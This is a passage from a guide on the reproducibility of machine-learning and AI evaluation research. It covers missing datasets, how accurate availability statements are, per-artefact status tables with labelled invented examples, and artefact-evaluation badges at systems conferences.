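When released datasets disappear, the cause is often mundane. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of software fault datasets, found that 6.6% had once been public but were no longer available. University web pages had stopped loading, hosting services had removed files, a shortened link had stopped working, and one team had accidentally lost its dataset.

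When a link is dead, it is worth searching the archives for a copy. A study cited in *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) found that 68% of code links in papers had a copy in Software Heritage, which preserves public code, and 81% had one in a web archive. These services can save only what was once public, so they cannot help if the repository was always empty.

### Why authors do not follow through

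Authors get most of the credit for a paper when a conference or journal accepts it. Tidying the files afterwards is extra work for little reward, as Hussey points out, and it competes with the next paper. Citations could in principle provide a reward. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without, though they accept that this is only a correlation.

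They have little sympathy for authors who say they had no time to polish their software, arguing that if the code is a mess, the results may be unreliable too. They also reject the excuse that the developer has left, because tidying the code should be part of the job even for an intern. This is good advice for a laboratory planning its next project, but it does not help a reader whose only contact has left.

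Hussey contacted 56 researchers about their data. Three had left academia, two were on maternity leave and one had retired. Sixteen told him to ask a co-author, but almost none of them could give him a working address for that person. One researcher had recently wiped the laptop that held the data for several studies. Another was named in a paper as the contact for its data but had never had the data.

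Legal questions often come up only when somebody asks for the files. In four cases where authors had promised to share their data, but nobody had worked out how, Hussey turned to the data managers at the authors' universities. Eight months after his first emails, he was still negotiating in three. One set of proposed terms required the signatures of both universities' presidents and allowed him only to repeat the original analyses. An AI company's lawyers could cause a similar delay if they first hear about a benchmark after the paper appears.

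Journals and conferences rarely check whether authors keep their promises. *Promised Data Unavailable?*, by the psychologist Michèle Nuijten, describes an unusually clear case, in which her team sought the data from a clinical trial of a mindfulness-based therapy. The trial's authors had promised to put the data in a university repository when the journal accepted their paper, and to make them openly available 12 months after publication. The team first asked after that date, but received no reply in nine months of emailing. The journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, answered that it encourages sharing but does not require it, and that it could do nothing.

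Nuijten argues that it doesn't matter whether the journal requires sharing, because it had published a statement that turned out to be false. Requiring such statements without checking them may achieve very little. She cites a study of clinical trials in surgical journals, where data were available for 3.1% of trials both before and after the journals adopted a sharing policy. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. Of these, 334 had a declaration that data would be shared, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website. Some of the others may have been available elsewhere.

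### Releasing files before the deadline passes

The most reliable way to avoid a missing release is to release the files when submitting the paper. The code that produced the results must already exist, and the authors still have a reason to finish the work. Requiring authors to share also seems to help. Hussey cites a study of the journal *Cognition*, where the share of articles with open data rose from 22% to 62% after the journal made sharing compulsory. However, other pressures to share were growing at the same time, and more than a third of articles still had no open data.

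Early release matters especially for evaluations of commercial models, because the provider may retire the model before a late harness arrives.

Authors who have to delay a release should give a date and name a person who has the files. Hussey recommends giving an email address that does not depend on that person's employer, and a second contact would help readers if the first leaves research. But a date is not enough if the authors still have to act on it, as the mindfulness trial shows.

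Archives such as Zenodo let authors upload files before publication and set the date on which they become public, so nobody has to remember to release them later. The authors must settle the licence, remove personal data and tidy the files before uploading them. This is inconvenient, but it gets the work done while they still want the conference to publish their paper. They might later extend the embargo, but they would have to decide to do so, whereas an ordinary promise fails if everyone forgets it. The method does not suit hazardous test items, which may need to stay private indefinitely.

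Conferences could catch many of the remaining failures with a simple link check. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors provide a link by the camera-ready deadline, and that a reviewer confirm before the conference opens that it leads to the expected software. The proceedings website would then show either the link or a label such as "proprietary". Software could do most of the checking, as it did in their study. At NeurIPS 2025, 2,458 papers had a detected link that failed or a repository with no training or test code. If people spent two minutes checking each one, it would take about 82 hours in total, which is little work when shared among thousands of reviewers.

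Such a check would find dead links and empty repositories but not missing comparisons or preparation steps. It would also miss later deletions, so a conference could usefully run the software again after a year. Hicsonmez and colleagues promise in their appendix to publish their own study's code upon acceptance, although their first page already links to a repository.

To check a partial release, a conference needs to know what the authors intended to release. In 2026, the *Guidance to Authors on Contribution Types* from ECCV, another computer vision conference, required authors whose main contribution was a dataset or benchmark to list any parts they would keep private. Reviewers could not count those parts as contributions and would assume that everything else would be public. The organisers could then compare the files with the authors' claims.

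### Whether to punish broken promises

ECCV removes a paper from the proceedings if its main contribution is a dataset or benchmark that has no stable, working link by the camera-ready deadline. The NeurIPS evaluations track may also remove a paper if its dataset is still private. For other papers, ECCV only "expected" authors to release promised code by the camera-ready deadline, and stated no penalty. CVPR similarly expects authors who claim a dataset as a contribution to publish it by the camera-ready deadline.

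Nuijten suggests that, after publication, a journal could send a stern email, publish a correction stating that the data are not available, issue a formal statement of concern, or temporarily retract the paper until the authors share the data. Hussey raises the possibility of rejecting the authors' future submissions, which no journal did when he wrote. Hicsonmez et al. know of colleagues who already penalise papers without code informally, by never comparing their own methods with the methods in those papers.

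The harsher penalties call for caution. Somebody has to investigate each complaint, and Hussey notes that most journal staff are volunteers with too little time. Removing a paper also takes away results that may be sound, and it punishes every author for what may have been one person's neglect or an employer's decision. A student who wrote the evaluation code could lose a publication because a company's lawyers changed their minds. Breaking the promise is sometimes the right choice, for example if the authors find personal data in their transcripts after acceptance.

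Penalties could also encourage unhelpful behaviour. If a conference punishes only broken promises, authors are safest promising nothing, and if it punishes missing files, some will upload whatever passes the check. A penalty therefore works best where the conference already requires the artefact and has people who can tell whether a release is complete.

A correction avoids most of these problems. It leaves the results in place, is easy for a journal to issue, and lets readers know that they cannot get the files, which is what they most need to know. Removal is easier to justify for a new benchmark, because other researchers cannot use it without the files.

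## Writing the statement of reproducibility status

In a status statement, authors set out, for each artefact, what is available, where, when and on what conditions. Without one, readers may get this information only from a correction, after somebody has looked for the files and complained. Authors know these facts when they write the paper, so the main task is to word them in a way that lets readers check whether they are true.

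### How accurate availability statements are

Most of the evidence comes from medicine and biology. Vorland, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, read 400 articles on the biology of ageing and looked for whatever the authors had described as public. The authors claimed open data in 195 articles, and Vorland and colleagues found the data for 63% of these. The rate was 90% when the authors named a repository, 40% when they pointed to supplementary files, and zero when they wrote that the data were in the article itself. Some authors may have mistaken summary statistics for data, or chosen a standard sentence to get through review.

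Claims about code were rarer but more often accurate, with 81% of the 27 claims confirmed. A claim counted as confirmed if some of the raw data or code was found, so the share with complete files is probably lower.

Other counts are similar. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* covers 59 cancer studies whose authors declared public data. In 83% of them the data were accessible, but 64% lacked a unique, permanent identifier. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), reviewers checked 35 code links by hand. Three were inaccessible, two did not lead to repositories and one led to an empty repository. Vorland and colleagues also cite a review of 105 earlier studies, which estimated that 8% of medical articles declared public data but only 2% shared any. The review also found that sharing had not become more common over time, although declarations had.

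Authors who name a repository have usually had to put something in it first, which probably explains much of the difference. A form that requires the repository's address should therefore work better than one that offers a choice of ready-made sentences.

Evidence from computer science is thinner. Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, examined 168 conference papers on algorithms that improve solutions by imitating natural selection. In several, the authors had written that code or data would follow or were available on request, but Da Ros and colleagues could find none. They suspect that some of these statements were written for submission and never checked again for the final version. Only three papers came with enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors.

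### One row for each artefact

A table makes gaps harder to overlook than a paragraph does. Each artefact gets a row and one of five statuses.

| Status | When to use it | What else to give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available now | Any reader can open it today | Address, fixed version, licence |
| Gated | People who meet stated conditions can get it | The conditions, who decides and how long it takes |
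| Promised by a date | It exists but is not yet open | The date and the person responsible |
| Withheld | The authors have it and will not release it | The reason and a substitute |
| Never kept | The authors have no copy | The results that nobody can now check |

STAI-X (2026), a venue that runs a reproducibility check on accepted papers, has a checklist with similar labels for data: included, public, partly available, restricted and not available. "Not available" covers both files that authors withhold and files that nobody has. A reader could reasonably ask for the withheld files but would waste time asking for the others. "Partly available" is also hard to act on, and splitting the artefact into two rows is clearer.

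STAI-X asks for one row per figure or table instead of one per artefact. Authors give the exact command, the expected running time and how closely a rerun should match. In its sample row, a rerun takes about 3.5 hours on one graphics processor and should match within 0.5 percentage points. The row is marked "partial" because the real clinical data need a licence and the public files reproduce only a version with synthetic data. This layout suits a reader who wants to check one number. A table of artefacts can serve the same reader if it has a column for the claims each artefact supports.

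The address column should include a DOI or a commit, because the content at an address can change. Vorland and colleagues found an article that referred readers to a website for its analysis code. The domain had since expired and redirected to a site advertising lewd images.

The table should also show how much money and time a rerun takes, since a reader may be willing to spend $70 but not $40,000. The last column records who has rerun the work, when, and what results they got. "Nobody" is an acceptable entry. A co-author's rerun on a second computer is also worth recording, but it is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

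### The 2025 openness guidelines

The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines are standards that journals, funders and others can use to write their own policies. Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026), in *TOP 2025*, describe the current version, which replaced one from 2015. It has three categories, which apply separately to data, analysis code and other materials:

- Disclosed: the researchers state whether the item is available and, if so, where.
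- Shared and cited: the item is in a trusted repository, and the paper cites it with a permanent identifier.
- Certified: somebody independent has confirmed that the deposit follows good practice.

Disclosure is an easy standard to meet, since "not available" satisfies it, but it would still be an improvement in many fields. Half the articles that Vorland and colleagues read had no statement about data, and 92% had none about code.

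The new version makes computational reproducibility a separate standard, which requires an independent party to obtain the reported results from the same data and procedures. The 2015 version included this requirement in the strictest level for both data and code, although code is not enough to reproduce a result without the data. Separating reproducibility from sharing makes it clear that a certified deposit may contain code that no outsider has run. A status table needs the same separation, so the address and the history of reruns have their own columns.

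Grant and colleagues also dropped the old guidelines' numbered levels, which had implied that stricter was always better. The organisation behind TOP has ended a scheme that scored journals on their policies. One concern was that standards can encourage people to comply for show. Authors could do this with a status table by filling it with "available now" and linking to files that do not work. The column on reruns offers some protection, because an honest entry requires that somebody has tried to rerun the work.

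The guidelines are less helpful with material outside the researchers' control. For example, they have no category for a commercial model that its provider has retired. They also have no category for artefacts that researchers have only promised to release.

### Wording that a reader can check

Authors should use the present tense only for what a reader can open today. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), a benchmark paper, answers "Yes" to the NeurIPS question about open data and code, but its justification describes a future release, with full public access "most likely within 30 days". A reader cannot tell when the 30 days begin. The accurate answer would have been "No", followed by a date. Such ambiguity is common. According to *Reproducibility in NLP*, some authors who planned to release code on acceptance answered "yes" to the checklist, some "no" and some "N/A".

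Even specialists can get this statement wrong. Hicsonmez and colleagues link to a public repository and write in their abstract that "code and supporting materials are available", but in the first appendix they write that all the study's code "will be made publicly available upon acceptance". Both could be true if the repository holds only the supporting materials, such as their example notebooks, though the appendix text is more probably left over from the submitted version. A later appendix gives a different address for the notebooks, with a name that suggests an anonymous copy made for reviewers. A reader cannot tell from the paper whether the code behind its main figures is public.

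If it is, they could delete the promise and give the same address and commit everywhere. If it is not, the abstract should mention only the notebooks, and the appendix should give a date for the rest. The easiest way to avoid such conflicts is to describe the release only in the status table and have the abstract, checklist and appendix refer to it.

A promise needs a date and a responsible person. "Code will be released upon acceptance" has neither, does not specify which code, and lapses if the conference rejects the paper. An invented team could write this instead:

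> The harness, grader prompt and analysis script will be public under the MIT licence by 6 November 2026, whether or not this paper is accepted. They are already in a Zenodo deposit that opens on that date. The first author is responsible for the release.

On 7 November, anyone can find out whether the team kept this promise.

Readers need to know why anything was withheld and to have the best available substitute. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a good example. It tests whether changes to a prompt cause models to fail simple reasoning tasks, and counts a wrong answer as an error only after a reviewer has examined it. The authors answer "No" to the question about open data and code, although they provide the tasks, scripts, settings and a table of the reviewers' decisions. By default, they provide a hash of each model reply and withhold the full text until they have checked whether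 the models' terms allow redistribution.

They also explain that readers can reproduce the tables and counts from the public files, but would need the private archive or a new run to reread the replies. They could add that nobody can repeat one of the reviewers' tasks without the replies, namely checking that the software had extracted each model's answer correctly. They also give no date for finishing their check of the terms.

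Finally, authors should identify any result that nobody can reproduce. This paper counts errors from its earliest runs, for which only the models' names were recorded and not their exact versions, and it acknowledges that a rerun would be less certain to use the same models. Disclosing this can save another team days of looking for a mistake in its own setup.

### From blind review to the final version

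Under double-blind review, authors need a separate copy of their files for reviewers. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) extend the anonymity rule to links to code and data.

Copying the files into a new repository is safer than renaming the old one, because its version history usually contains the name and email address of everyone who changed a file. Names can also remain in licence notices, folder paths, saved notebook output and the name of a storage account. Authors can search the copy for each person's name, username and institution, then open the link on a computer where nobody is logged in. The link should work until after the decision, which at NeurIPS 2026 came 20 weeks after the paper deadline.

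Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that a licence agreement for gated data could reveal the identity of an author or a reviewer. They recommend an anonymous online notebook in which reviewers can recompute the scores without installing anything.

If an artefact is behind an anonymous link at submission, the statement should report that reviewers can access it now and that public release is still only promised. Publishing a hash of each data file at submission lets readers confirm later that the public files are the ones reviewers saw. This won't work for files from which authors' names were removed for review, because restoring the names changes the hash.

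Authors then need to revise every row for the camera-ready deadline. The entries below are invented.

| At submission | In the final version |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers can open the harness through the anonymous link; public by 6 November 2026 | The harness is public on Zenodo, version 1.0 |
| The first author is responsible for the release | Maria Lund answers questions at a permanent email address |
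| The team is checking 300 transcripts for personal data | 296 transcripts are public; the team withholds four that contain customers' names |
| Nobody outside the team has rerun the test | A colleague at another university reran it on 20 October 2026 |

Searching the manuscript for "will", "available", "anonymous" and "upon acceptance" should find most of the sentences that need to change. The final statement should have a date, because a provider may retire a model the following month. Since a published paper is hard to correct, authors can keep a current copy of the table in the repository's README.

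### Three invented statements

The first is for the invented test of 400 legal questions. It is an open benchmark, so most of the rows are "available now".

**Invented statement 1: an open benchmark, status on 6 November 2026**

| Artefact | Status | Address and version | Licence | Claims it supports | Cost and time of a rerun | Who has rerun it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 questions and answer key | Available now | Zenodo DOI, version 1.0 | CC BY 4.0 | The answer key is right | 2 hours for a lawyer to check 50 answers | An outside lawyer checked 50 and disputed one |
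| Harness and grader prompt | Available now | Zenodo DOI, version 1.0 | MIT | A scored 62% and B 57% | $70, 3 hours | A colleague at another university: 61.5% and 57.5% |
| Answers and marks for each question | Available now | Zenodo DOI, version 1.0 | CC BY 4.0 | A leads B by 5 points | Free, 2 minutes to recount | A co-author on a second computer: exact match |
| Lawyers' answers to 100 questions | Promised by 15 January 2027; Maria Lund is responsible | Zenodo deposit that opens on that date | CC BY 4.0 | Lawyers scored 70% | Free, 2 minutes to recount | Nobody |
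| Annotators' first labels | Never kept | None | None | Annotators agreed on 91% of answers | Impossible | Nobody |

The 91% agreement cannot be reproduced because the team saved only the final labels. Reruns of either model should score within 3.5 points of the original while the provider still offers the same version.

The next statement is for an agent evaluation with 150 office tasks. The team wrote all the tasks together, then chose 50 at random as a private hold-out. The agent used a commercial model, C, which its provider has since retired.

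**Invented statement 2: an agent evaluation on a retired model, status on 6 November 2026**

| Artefact | Status | Address and version | Licence | Claims it supports | Cost and time of a rerun | Who has rerun it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 public tasks, harness and environment image | Available now | Zenodo DOI, version 1.2 | Apache 2.0 | Others can test new agents in the same way | $400, 9 hours per agent | Another laboratory, with a different model |
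| Transcripts and marks for the public tasks | Available now | Zenodo DOI, version 1.2 | CC BY 4.0 | C solved 54 of 100 | Free, 5 minutes to recount | A colleague outside the team: 54 |
| Marks for the hold-out, under coded identifiers | Available now | Zenodo DOI, version 1.2 | CC BY 4.0 | C solved 24 of 50 | Free, 1 minute to recount | A colleague outside the team: 24 |
| 50 hold-out tasks and their transcripts | Withheld, so that developers cannot train on them; the public tasks are the substitute | Hash published on 3 March 2026 | None | The hold-out marks are right | $200, 5 hours; the team will test new agents on request | Nobody outside the team |
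| Model C, version of 2 November 2025 | Never kept; the provider retired it on 30 September 2026 | None | Provider's terms | Both scores | Impossible | Nobody |

Neither of C's scores can be reproduced. Readers can verify the 54 from the transcripts, but they have to trust the team's marking for the 24.

The laboratory's entry in the first row needs its qualification because the laboratory's run shows that the harness works on someone else's computers but provides no evidence that C solved 54 tasks.

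The last statement is for the invented developer discussed earlier, whose model answered 8 of 50 dangerous laboratory questions. Here the developer follows the more cautious policy, which requires extra protections.

**Invented statement 3: a dangerous-capability test for a regulator, status on 15 June 2026**

| Artefact | Status | Address and version | Licence | Claims it supports | Cost and time of a rerun | Who has rerun it |
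| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold and verdict rule | Available now | Safety policy, version 3, archived on 12 January 2026 | CC BY 4.0 | The model needs extra protections | Free, 1 minute | An outside evaluator: same verdict |
| Marks by topic and five harmless sample questions | Available now | Zenodo DOI, version 1.0 | CC BY 4.0 | The model answered 8 of 50 | Free, 1 minute to recount | An outside evaluator: 8 |
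| Questions, answer key, outputs and elicitation prompts | Gated: the regulator's cleared staff, within 5 working days | Sealed archive; hash published on 2 June 2026 | Confidential use only | The marks are right | 2 days for a biologist | The regulator's biologist: 8 |
| Tested model without safeguards | Gated: evaluators under contract, at the company's office | Internal version 41 | Contract | The score holds in a new run | $900, 2 days | An outside evaluator, 9 June 2026: 9 of 50 |
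| Prompts discarded in the first week | Never kept | None | None | The team tried hard to get a high score | Impossible | Nobody |

The public cannot reproduce the score, because the questions are hazardous and the released model has safeguards. Nobody can reproduce the first week of elicitation.

Most readers cannot see the gated rows, so the statement still needs to explain why the rows are gated and offer a substitute. These readers can check that 8 correct answers lead to the stated verdict, but not that the answers were correct. The evaluator's count of 9 out of 50 would raise the upper end of the interval to about 27%, which would not change the verdict.

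### Whether reviewers punish candour

NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward openness, though authors may fear that a table with "withheld" and "never kept" in it will give reviewers a reason to reject the paper. NeurIPS also warns authors in its checklist that it would be worse for reviewers to discover an unacknowledged limitation.

It is unclear how closely reviewers follow such instructions. Pineau and colleagues found that, for many questions on the NeurIPS 2019 checklist, answering "yes" was associated with a higher acceptance rate, while answering "no" was not associated with a higher rate for any question. The data behind *Reproducibility in NLP* show a similar pattern, except that papers with "yes" to every question were accepted less often than the trend predicted. The study suggests that some of those authors ticked every box without describing their papers accurately. Papers with and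 without a link to code had nearly the same acceptance rate.

Larger gaps may matter more. Some authors collected new data but admitted that they neither shared it nor described how they collected it. Conferences accepted 28.9% of these papers, compared with 39.4% overall. The lower rate may be due to the missing material or to weaker papers rather than to the admission. A fair test would compare papers whose authors admitted a gap with similar papers that had the same gap but whose authors did not admit it. None of these studies included that comparison.

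Many reviewers may not notice the gap. Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 submissions to recent computer vision conferences, 16 of which included code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, and both just praised the effort. Yet several reviewers of other papers asked about plans to release code, and reviewers sometimes give credit for a promise to release it.

The more realistic danger is therefore that reviewers will favour papers that promise everything "upon acceptance" over papers that are candid about what is missing. Telling reviewers to reward honesty does not prevent this, because a vague promise does not look dishonest. AAAI addresses the problem by having reviewers assume that promised material will never appear. At conferences without such a rule, authors can reduce the risk by stating, next to each gap, what a reviewer can still check. "We withhold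 50 tasks, but we release the marks for all 50, along with 100 other tasks of the same kind" is as honest as "we withhold 50 tasks" and gives a reviewer much less reason to object.

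## Having artefacts checked by reviewers

Paper reviewers seldom run the files that authors provide, so some conferences appoint a separate committee for artefact evaluation. Its members obtain the files, try to run them and award badges that appear on the paper. Software engineering researchers started the practice in 2011, and it has since spread to conferences on computer systems and security. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 publication venues and found no artefact evaluation at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. MLSys, a smaller conference on machine-learning systems, does offer it.

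### From submission to badge

MLSys' *Call for Artifact Evaluations* for 2026 was open only to accepted papers. Taking part was optional and could not affect acceptance. Authors had until 8 March to submit the paper, a short description of the artefact and its hardware needs, and an appendix with a link to the files and instructions for checking them. The committee worked until 8 April, and authors learned the result on 16 April. The process was single-blind, so evaluators knew who the authors were but stayed anonymous themselves.

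EuroSys, a computer systems conference, has run a similar process since 2021. Ten of its organisers describe the steps in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025). Authors who submit an artefact write an appendix that lists their paper's main claims, the experiment behind each one, and how to compare new results with the published ones. Evaluators begin with a trial installation, known as "kicking the tires". They check that they have suitable hardware, can log in to any remote machines and can follow the instructions. In 2025 they had a week for this, which left time to ask for missing files or reassign the artefact.

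Evaluators then rerun the experiments and write a review that covers each badge the authors asked for. Authors see each review as soon as it is submitted. They can discuss it with the evaluator, who remains anonymous, and repair the files before the deadline. In *evaluator guide*, Crooks, Pirelli and colleagues call this a cooperative process, in which an artefact that fails at first can still earn its badges.

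After the evaluators agree on the badges, the authors deposit the final version under a DOI. This step needs checking too, because D'Elia and colleagues saw several authors accidentally delete important scripts or data while tidying the files.

### What each badge certifies

Most of these conferences use badges defined by the ACM, whose wording sysartifacts, a website for systems conferences, reproduces.

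| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | The authors' files are in a public archive | Whether the files are complete or work |
| Functional | The files are documented, consistent, complete and can be run | Whether they produce the paper's numbers |
| Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' files | Whether the remaining results hold, and whether the test is a good one |

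The first badge is easy to earn. secartifacts, a similar website for security conferences, sets no requirement for it on functionality, correctness or documentation.

The functional badge requires an artefact to be "complete", but EuroSys and many other conferences require only a minimal working example, not every experiment in the paper. cTuning, which publishes guidance for evaluators, usually asks authors for a small sample of data. A benchmark of 400 questions could therefore earn the badge after someone had run only ten of them.

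To award the reproduced badge, evaluators must get results consistent with the paper's main claims, within what sysartifacts' *Available Badges* calls "the allowed tolerance". At EuroSys, authors choose which claims to list, and evaluators have sometimes asked why a part of the paper they thought important was missing. The badge also shows only that the code can produce such results. Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that authors can submit working code while reporting numbers from a different, more favourable run.

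The badge definitions leave evaluators a lot of discretion. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two people judged 24 artefacts using a draft marking scheme based on the ACM's policy, and chose the same badges for only 54.2% of them. They disagreed, for instance, about whether "functional" requires a full reproduction or one representative run. A revised scheme settled such questions, and agreement on 60 new artefacts was strong (Cohen's kappa 0.85, where 1 is perfect). For the same reason, EuroSys gives authors and evaluators a checklist for each badge.

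### Five years at EuroSys

D'Elia and colleagues give these figures.

| Year | Papers accepted | Artefacts submitted | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Committee members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 14 | 50 |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 | 65 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 8 | 64 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 32 | 25 | 12 | 49 |
| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 21 | 93 |

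Over the five years, 56% of accepted papers entered artefact review and 26% earned the reproduced badge. D'Elia and colleagues write in their introduction that around 50% of accepted papers are considered reproducible, but that figure fits the functional badge. Judging by the success rates in their table, about 110 teams applied for the reproduced badge and roughly two-thirds got it. The worst year was 2023, when experiments ran too long, evaluators lacked special hardware and some authors had packaged their files badly.

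Checking artefacts takes considerable work. In 2022, according to sysartifacts, 65 evaluators wrote 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments on 33 artefacts, some 120,000 words in all. They had 47 days between submission and decision, but evaluators in 2025 had only 19 or 20. Most evaluators are students or early-career researchers, and few return for a second year, so each committee has to relearn many of the same lessons.

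This would be hard to copy at a large machine-learning conference. If each of the 5,290 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025 had an artefact reviewed by three evaluators, and each evaluator reviewed two artefacts, the conference would need about 8,000 evaluators.

Artefacts with badges seem to stay accessible. In March 2025, only two of the 161 artefacts with an available badge were inaccessible. One had been on Zenodo, which removed it at the uploader's request, so even archived artefacts can disappear. A study cited in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* also linked the ACM's available badge with long-term availability, but found that artefact evaluation generally did not make papers more visible.

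### Faults that badges miss

At software engineering venues, evaluators mostly check whether they can open, install and run the files in a reasonable time. Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, describe artefact evaluation at the conference ICSE and at the *Journal of Systems and Software*, where Treude helps run it. At both, taking part is voluntary and happens after a paper is accepted. Treude and colleagues argue that evaluators rarely go on to check whether an artefact supports the paper's claims.

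Siddiq and colleagues inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used language models for software engineering. Of the 477 links to replication files, 19 were broken or private and 64 led to files that were incomplete or could not run. Only 63 papers had an artefact badge, and more than half of those papers were from 2025.

Among the 2025 papers, 21% of those with a badge had faults in their code, such as missing scripts, compared with 34% of those without. But 50% of the badged papers failed to record exact versions of software, data or models, compared with 39% of the others. The groups are small, and careful authors may be more likely to apply for badges. A paper that releases no code also has fewer versions to record, so an inspector is less likely to find one missing. Even so, a badge does not guarantee that an artefact will still work a year later.

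Siddiq and colleagues write that over 40% of recent functional artefacts "fail within months". They describe inspecting files rather than rerunning them over time, so it is safer to read the figure as the share at risk of failing.

### Evaluating a language-model evaluation

Artefact committees developed to review software that evaluators could run themselves, but with a hosted model, somebody has to pay for every call. secartifacts' *Evaluator guide* allows commercial cloud services only if they are absolutely necessary and the authors will pay, under an agreed plan to limit the cost. The same rule could work for model calls, with a fixed spending limit. It would be better for the conference to hold the account, because authors who control it might see which questions the evaluators choose. If the calls pass through the authors' own server, the authors could also return stored answers.

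Siddiq and colleagues want badge schemes to require at least one open model, which a committee could still test after the provider retires the commercial one. In that case, the appendix should state which models the evaluators ran. Otherwise, readers may think a reproduced badge confirms the commercial model's score.

Agent evaluations can take too long for evaluators to repeat in full. In the invented office-task evaluation, running one agent on the 100 public tasks takes 9 hours and costs $400. An evaluator with three weeks and a second artefact to check might have time to do this once, but probably not the five repeats used to calculate a published average. Evaluators can instead run a random selection of tasks and read the original transcripts for some of the others.

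A grader may also have changed since the original run, so evaluators should regrade the saved answers before paying for new ones.

Secret test items are the most awkward artefacts to have reviewed. MLSys' committee keeps artefacts confidential, and ACM CAIS, a conference on AI systems, lets authors whose software cannot be public apply for the functional and reproduced badges without the available one. But three or four evaluators may see each artefact, and each extra person makes a leak more likely. Many evaluators are students who volunteered through a web form. Authors can protect the items by letting evaluators work on the authors' machines, but this requires more trust in the authors. Hazardous questions should go only to vetted specialists.

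### A reviewer's order of work

In the invented legal test, two models each answer 400 questions. A reviewer with a day and $50 cannot check everything in it, so they should start with the checks that take the least time and money.

| Step | Time | Cost | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open every link | 20 minutes | Free | Missing files, wrong versions, pages that need a login |
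| Recompute the scores from saved outputs | 1 hour | Free | Counting errors, dropped questions, wrong marks |
| Rerun 100 random questions | 2 hours | $18 | Missing settings, a broken harness, large differences in score |
| Run the whole test | 3 hours | $70 | Smaller differences in score |

The reviewer should open the links without logging in, and compare the files with the authors' status statement.

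The reviewer can recompute the scores by running the authors' script and by counting the marks independently. Each model should have exactly one mark per question, or the stated number if there were several runs. Marking about 30 answers by hand can also help catch a faulty grader. If the saved outputs give 58% and the paper reports 62%, the authors need to explain the difference before anyone pays for new answers.

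For the partial rerun, the reviewer should pick questions at random instead of using the authors' demonstration, then compare the new and old marks for each one. Under the rerun test described earlier, with the same example figures, rerunning 100 questions would detect a change of about 7 points or more, and rerunning all 400 would detect a change of about 3.5 or more. The smaller rerun can therefore show that a score is badly wrong, but could not confirm model A's 5-point lead over model B.

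The full run is worth doing only if the earlier steps go well and the paper's main claim depends on a small difference. Here it would exceed the budget, so the reviewer should stop after the third step and report how much they checked.

The reviewer should also record every repair. Wu and colleagues use a five-level scale that starts with running the files as documented and rises through installing missing software, fixing file paths and making compatibility changes. At the top level, the evaluator has changed something that matters to the result, such as the model, the metric or the core data processing. An artefact that needs such a change cannot earn a functional badge. Wu and colleagues also built an AI agent that follows their scheme, and it chose the same badges as people for 71% of artefacts.

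### Checking logs and metrics during review

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose including much of the second step in ordinary paper review. Authors would have to submit two kinds of material for each experiment that supports a main claim.

One artefact that reviewers check is the experiment log, which identifies the result it supports and gives the size of the dataset and model, the computing power, the training settings, the learning curves and the final scores. Reviewers check that the log matches the paper and look for bad practice, such as training on more data than the authors reported. For an evaluation of a hosted model, a run log with the model version, dates, settings and failed requests would have to replace the learning curves.

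Reviewers can also check a results file that contains the model's outputs, the correct answers and the code that computes the score, preferably in an anonymous online notebook. A reviewer confirms that nobody has removed the difficult items, reads the code, runs it and compares the score with the one reported in the paper. To limit the work, only one reviewer per paper needs to do this.

Each accepted paper would then carry three labels on the conference's website.

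| Indicator | Possible labels |
| --- | --- |
| Experiment logs | consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent, unavailable |
| Checked metrics | similar enough, questionably different, definitely different, unavailable |
| Software | link to a repository, proprietary, unmaintained |

The ratings for logs and metrics would count towards the decision on the paper, and later papers could list checked results separately from unchecked ones. Hicsonmez and colleagues say the ratings would not certify that the outputs are genuine or that the experiment was sound. They suggest that conferences start by rating logs and add metrics later.

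Authors could ask for an exemption, for example because their data are private, their output files are very large or a benchmark's answers are hidden on a server. Copyright would not be grounds for exemption, since reviewers already keep submissions confidential. But under the plan conferences would also publish the material afterwards, which a copyright owner might not allow, so they would need to let authors mark some files as for reviewers only.

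In the five-reviewer trial mentioned earlier, the script that took about 5 minutes to check used only public software, while the one that took 45 minutes to an hour had a custom metric. Hicsonmez and colleagues expect the whole check to take less than an hour for most papers. At NeurIPS, each reviewer would do about one such check on top of four to six ordinary reviews.

The trial measured only time, not whether reviewers would notice a mistake. Planting errors in half the scripts and counting how many the reviewers found would be more informative. Many evaluation papers also have their own grader, so the longer time is probably the better estimate for them.

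### Forged outputs

The scheme's main weakness is that authors can forge the outputs. A language model could write 400 plausible answers in a few minutes, and a reviewer who recomputed the score from them would rate it "similar enough".

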